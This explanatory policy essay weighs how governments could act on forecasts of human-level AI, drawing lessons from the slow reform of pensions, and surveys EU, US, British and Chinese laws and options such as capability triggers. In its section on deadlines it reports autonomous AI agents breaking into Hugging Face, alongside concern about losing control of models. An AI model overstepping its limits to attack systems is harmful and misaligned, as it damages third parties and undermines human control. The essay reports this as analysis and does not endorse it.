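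The government also provided another £500 million in its latest Budget for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This spending makes sense whether AI overtakes experts in 2028 or 2045, and existing cyberattacks would justify much of it. A budget that assumed a short timeline would look different because it would have to allow for large changes in wages, tax revenue and unemployment within a few years.

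### Has any government adopted a date?

Britain has not adopted a date for human-level AI. There is no clear sign that any other government has published one or used one in its budget, though a classified assessment could contain one.

The European Union has come closest to publicly accepting a forecast of AI progress. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected it in 2026, and used this to argue for a more flexible budget. That year is nearly over, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague to check. A line in a speech also does not commit the Commission to a forecast in the way that the trustees' signatures commit the American government to a depletion date of 2032.

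In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets policy on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy but contains no forecast of when AI might match human abilities. The Chinese government publishes dates, but they are targets, which reveal little about what it thinks AI will be able to do by then. For example, its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

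Some heads of state have also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by urging immediate limits on using AI to improve itself. Leaders can sign such a call because they expect superhuman AI next year, or because they think even a small chance of it is too dangerous to ignore.

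## Which lessons carry over to acting on AI forecasts?

Britain's prime minister has warned that AI is near a dangerous tipping point, but Britain has no law on the most advanced AI models. The European Union and California have such laws, though neither passed them because of an official forecast of when AI would match human ability. No government has publicly accepted a date, so an action lag on AI has barely begun anywhere. The record on pensions can still suggest which causes of delay will apply to AI and which remedies might work.

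### What governments have done so far

| Stage | Measures, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speech or plan | China's plan for a general AI law (2023); US Senate talks on an AI safety bill (September 2026); Britain's Manchester Compact (30 November 2026) |
| Commission or committee | Blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI (30 November 2026); Britain's cabinet committee on AI (announced the same day) |
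| Law passed, not yet in force | New York's law on advanced AI (due January 2027); EU duties for high-risk systems (due December 2027 and August 2028) |
| Law in force | China's rules on generative AI (August 2023); California's law on advanced AI (January 2026); EU powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) |

Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. AI companies and other developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth aim is to use AI for good and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

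Burnham has not yet proposed any limits or penalties. The 1992 climate convention had none either, and emissions kept rising. But the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also began without limits, and governments agreed on limits two years later.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill and that the government has no timetable for one, though he conceded that governments might need safeguards before the summit. His party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. At the party's conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK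 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but no law forbids the training itself.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

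Duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start on the same day in August, and those for high-risk AI built into products a year later. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, a delay of 12 months. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes it to the need to get technical standards and support measures ready first. Many national authorities were not ready either. Governments had until August 2025 to name a contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report.

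The EU's delay looks like the suspension of the pension rules, but it is weak evidence that the EU is retreating from regulating advanced AI, because the delayed duties affect many ordinary firms. The EU kept to its schedule for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

In the United States, the states have acted first. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's law is similar. Republicans in Congress had planned to override state AI laws, but *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in November upended that plan. Hashim (2026) thinks strong federal legislation is now much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

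Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the administration prefers light regulation and that any bill would have to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Hashim's count on the morning after the election, the Democrats would have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

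China mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as public chatbots. Its cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the national legislature has not passed one.

### A short horizon and a long action lag

Nine of the measures on ageing in France, Germany, China and the United States took effect, with lags of 3 to 36 years and a median of 8. If a government accepted an AI timelines forecast at the end of 2026, its law would take effect at the end of 2029 with the shortest of those lags, or at the end of 2034 with the median lag.

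The table compares those dates with several forecasts, counting to the end of each forecast year. The range of 2030 to 2040 comes from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND in which Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider AGI plausible in that period or even earlier. The forecasts describe different abilities, so their dates need not agree.

| Forecast | Law after 3 years | Law after 8 years |
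|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | 2 years late | 7 years late |
| RAND study, early end: 2030 | 1 year to spare | 4 years late |
| Metaculus: AGI, about 2033 | 4 years to spare | 1 year late |
| RAND study, late end: 2040 | 11 years to spare | 6 years to spare |
| Survey of AI researchers: better than people at every task, 2047 | 18 years to spare | 13 years to spare |

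A minister can assign a probability to each row instead of picking one. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that AI will reach the level she is worried about by the end of 2029, a 30% chance that it will do so in the following five years, and a 40% chance that it will take longer. A law with a three-year lag then has a 70% chance of being in time, and one with an eight-year lag has a 40% chance.

The delays in pension reform may be too pessimistic a guide, because an AI law need not take money from millions of people. California's AI law took about a year from its introduction to its first day in force. But in the EU, the first duties for high-risk systems will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. General-purpose models became a major political issue only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Commission could begin enforcing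 the rules on them three years and eight months later.

But these laws mostly make companies disclose, test and report. A law that stopped a company from training its most profitable system would meet far more resistance and probably take longer. Under Britain's plan, a year would also pass before ministers committed to a bill. If they introduced one straight after the G20 summit and it moved as fast as California's, it would take effect in late 2028.

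### Waiting, voters and deadlines

The usual economic case for waiting is much weaker when the horizon is short. The landfill with a 30% chance of leaking in 20 years was worth sealing at once only if a later clean-up would cost more than six times as much as sealing it. If the leak might come in two years, sealing would be worthwhile if the clean-up cost three and a half times as much.

Waiting for more information makes more sense for AI than it did for pensions. Pension forecasts concerned people who were already alive, so demographers had little left to learn by waiting. Seeing another year of new AI systems may resolve much of the uncertainty in AI forecasts, but that year may also be most of the time governments have to act.

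Fear of voters should also matter less. Britain must hold an election by August 2029, so if a dangerous system arrived in 2028, the present government would probably have to deal with it. Politicians would be imposing costs to prevent a problem in their own term, not to help whoever governs in 2060. The first costs of regulation would fall on a few companies rather than on every worker's pay.

The public seems willing to support AI regulation. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a British regulator and cites three polls. In early 2025, 78% of the public thought the government should regulate AI. That December, 89% wanted an independent regulator, and in 2026, 85% wanted stronger laws. Even among the 16% of respondents in the 2026 poll who were most hopeful about AI, 79% wanted stronger laws. The polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend,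 and respondents could agree that AI should be safe without giving anything up.

Broad support also puts little pressure on a government if few people base their votes on the issue. Hashim judges that AI did not decide most votes in the American elections. Voters did pass more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, but data centres are much easier to notice than safety tests. Similarly, people favour disaster preparedness in surveys but seldom reward politicians for it at elections. Politicians therefore risk less by regulating AI than by cutting pensions, but they may not gain much from it.

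The lack of a deadline is a more serious problem. When a pension fund runs out, benefits fall by law, and Congress has usually acted shortly before that. Nothing comparable happens on a known date if an AI bill fails. The G20 summit is a deadline of sorts, but governments could miss it without immediate loss, as some Colorado River states missed theirs.

Incidents have partly replaced deadlines. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes growing concern in Congress about developers losing control of their models. He reports that the main reason for the Senate talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who thought AI companies were failing to act responsibly.

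Burnham's warning also followed an attack, on Britain's welfare department. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The only law he firmly promised that day was a cyber security bill, which he admits does not fully deal with AI. Incidents tend to produce laws against the damage people have just seen. Governments also can't rely on incidents to prompt them in time, because the first really serious one may come too late for a law to help.

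### Rival companies and rival states

In Alesina and Drazen's model, a war of attrition ends because waiting hurts both sides. But a company that keeps developing AI during negotiations can earn money and extend its lead, so waiting may not hurt it. Even a tiny chance that its rivals will stop first is then enough to keep it going. Governments are in a similar position. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that American officials and some executives say slowing down could give China an advantage.

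The model fits AI imperfectly, because a budget dispute ends when one side concedes, whereas a company that stops alone may change very little. That gives every company a reason to want a rule that binds all of them. Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that chief executives thought it was "time to slow down" on self-improving models, and AI companies have told Burnham that governments need to intervene.

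DuPont took a similar position on CFCs in 1986, and an agreement followed within a year. But DuPont expected to sell a substitute, whereas an AI company that slows down has no equivalent product. Some critics also distrust the AI companies' motives. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the call to "pace the frontier" almost wholesale from Anthropic's chief executive.

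The small number of parties should make an agreement on AI easier to reach. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, note that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced development, so an agreement would need far fewer participants than one on climate. This concentration also means that Britain has chosen to wait for countries it can do little to influence. Ritchie would have Britain legislate first, which would give it something to trade in negotiations and evidence of what works. The argument is persuasive for safety tests, which a government can require of anyone who sells in its market, but much less so for a halt to training, which British law could not impose on a company in California.

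### Who holds the information

Social Security's actuaries have the programme's own records and a legal duty to publish what they find. Governments know much less about AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator found. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Ritchie points out that it can't compel companies to cooperate or to fix the problems it finds. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

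Inertia seems to matter too. American cities were much more likely to keep a new message if they already sent a similar one, and the British government has likewise preferred to rely on existing regulators. In January 2026, Lord Leong told the House of Lords for the government that these regulators could apply common principles in their own fields, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers gave much the same answer in November to a parliamentary committee that wanted a dedicated law. Existing regulators may be the right bodies to deal with AI in hospitals or banks, but none of them is responsible for unreleased models.

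### Measures worth taking on any timeline

If nobody can agree on a date, governments can start with measures that would be useful whatever the date. According to a summary in the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, the May 2026 paper *Timelines and Policy Preparedness* argues that policymakers need to prepare rather than predict, and recommends scenario planning and "no-regrets" actions.

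About 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed the same idea in Washington in September 2025, and some warned against basing policy on any single timeline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out options based on their discussion, such as giving the government its own capacity to test models and rehearsing what it would do if somebody lost control of one.

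*AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has the most detailed list. Evaluators rated more than 40 measures in five imagined futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI automates its own development, and kept the 20 that did well in all five. These include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, using AI to defend important computer systems, funding basic safety research and making tax systems less vulnerable if AI replaces workers. The tax measure would matter to pay-as-you-go pensions, which are funded from wages.

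This is a sensible way to start, but it leaves out measures needed in only one future. A temporary halt to training would be wasteful in a plateau but might be essential in a takeoff, so it would be unlikely to pass a test of usefulness in all five futures. A measure that is useful in every future can still have powerful opponents. CFG rates a single European capital market as very urgent, but also very difficult and politically unpromising.

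Pension politics suggests that governments will adopt the cheap items on a no-regrets list and leave the rest. They may not adopt even the cheap ones, since American cities dropped most of the messages they had tested. The list is more likely to work if each item goes to an office that already does something similar and has the money to do more.

### Triggers tied to measured abilities

A government could decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain ability. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for systems that can automate research or work alone for long periods. The World Economic Forum council proposed in July 2026 that skill at cyberattacks could be an early sign of wider progress. These signposts only inform ministers, whereas a trigger set in law would change companies' legal duties without a new vote, as an automatic adjustment rule changes pensions.

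Suppose a law requires independent testing once AI can complete 40-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate, and a licence once it can complete 160-hour tasks at the same rate. The second threshold is two doublings above the first, so regulators have 14 months between the two steps if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and eight months if it doubles every four. Parliament doesn't have to agree on a date, but it does have to pass both steps at the start, because eight months is less time than California took to pass a fairly modest law.

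The EU and California already use triggers based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. A fixed threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable systems unless somebody updates it.

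Pension rules lasted best where the main parties had designed them together and each correction was small. A trigger that stopped AI training would risk being overridden, as Congress kept doing with Medicare's fee formula. It would take effect just as the technology became most valuable, when ministers would be under pressure from companies and worried about China. A trigger for testing or incident reporting has a better chance of surviving. No AI trigger could give people the 15 years' notice that Denmark gives before raising the pension age.

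Somebody independent also has to do the measuring. Canada dismissed its chief actuary after a dispute over a calculation worth a fraction of a percentage point in contributions, and the sums at stake in AI are much larger. According to Uuk, an open letter to EU leaders in November objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

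### A preparedness report for Europe

Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", led by someone with political authority and technical credibility. The report would cover Europe's economy, institutions and security. It would take about six months and go to the heads of government at a dedicated event.

Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report got attention, but a year later the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11%, according to the Draghi Observatory and Implementation Index. Pension reports have a similarly mixed record. Rocard's White Paper led at first only to a debate, while Germany's 2003 commission supplied a finished formula that soon became law.

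A preparedness report would therefore be more useful if it contained draft laws and governments had to respond to it by a set date. Six months is a short time to produce such a report, but it is not short compared with the shortest forecasts. If von der Leyen ordered one in January 2027, it would arrive in July, and a law that followed after the shortest pension lag would take effect in July 2030.

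Independent experts have already written something close to it. No EU institution commissioned *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which they drafted between May and September, and one of them presented it to the EU's AI Board on 18 November. The Commission's own envoy has a different focus. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that his blueprint calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and the deadline he set is for keeping up with the US and China.

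### The danger of acting on a wrong forecast

A government that acts early may act on a wrong forecast. China's one-child policy followed alarming projections within months and lasted for decades. AI forecasts are far less reliable than population forecasts. A law based on an AI forecast could protect today's largest companies from competitors, or keep useful medical systems off the market for years. Londono therefore wants Congress to address the main concerns with light rules that don't hold back innovation.

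The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for. That suited software for screening job applicants but not a chatbot with many uses, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the act became law.

But waiting also relies on a forecast that there will be time to act later. CFG warns both against betting on one future and against waiting for clarity until it is too late. It is better to ask how much a measure would cost if the forecast proved wrong. Suppose a minister gives a forecast of disaster a one in ten chance of being right, and early action would prevent all of the damage. A £1 billion testing system would be worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than £10 billion, while a £100 billion halt to training would have to prevent more than £1 trillion of damage.

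On this reasoning, the objection is weak against requirements for testing and incident reports, because a later parliament could repeal them and lose little more than the money already spent. It is much stronger against a long halt, particularly by one country, because that country's companies may not recover their position even after parliament repeals the halt.

Legislators could limit the harm from a mistaken law by making it expire after, say, three years unless they renew it. That would have helped with the one-child policy, which lasted long after the evidence had turned against it. But an expiry date also lets opponents easily end a good law, since they only have to prevent agreement on renewing it, as happened on the Colorado River.
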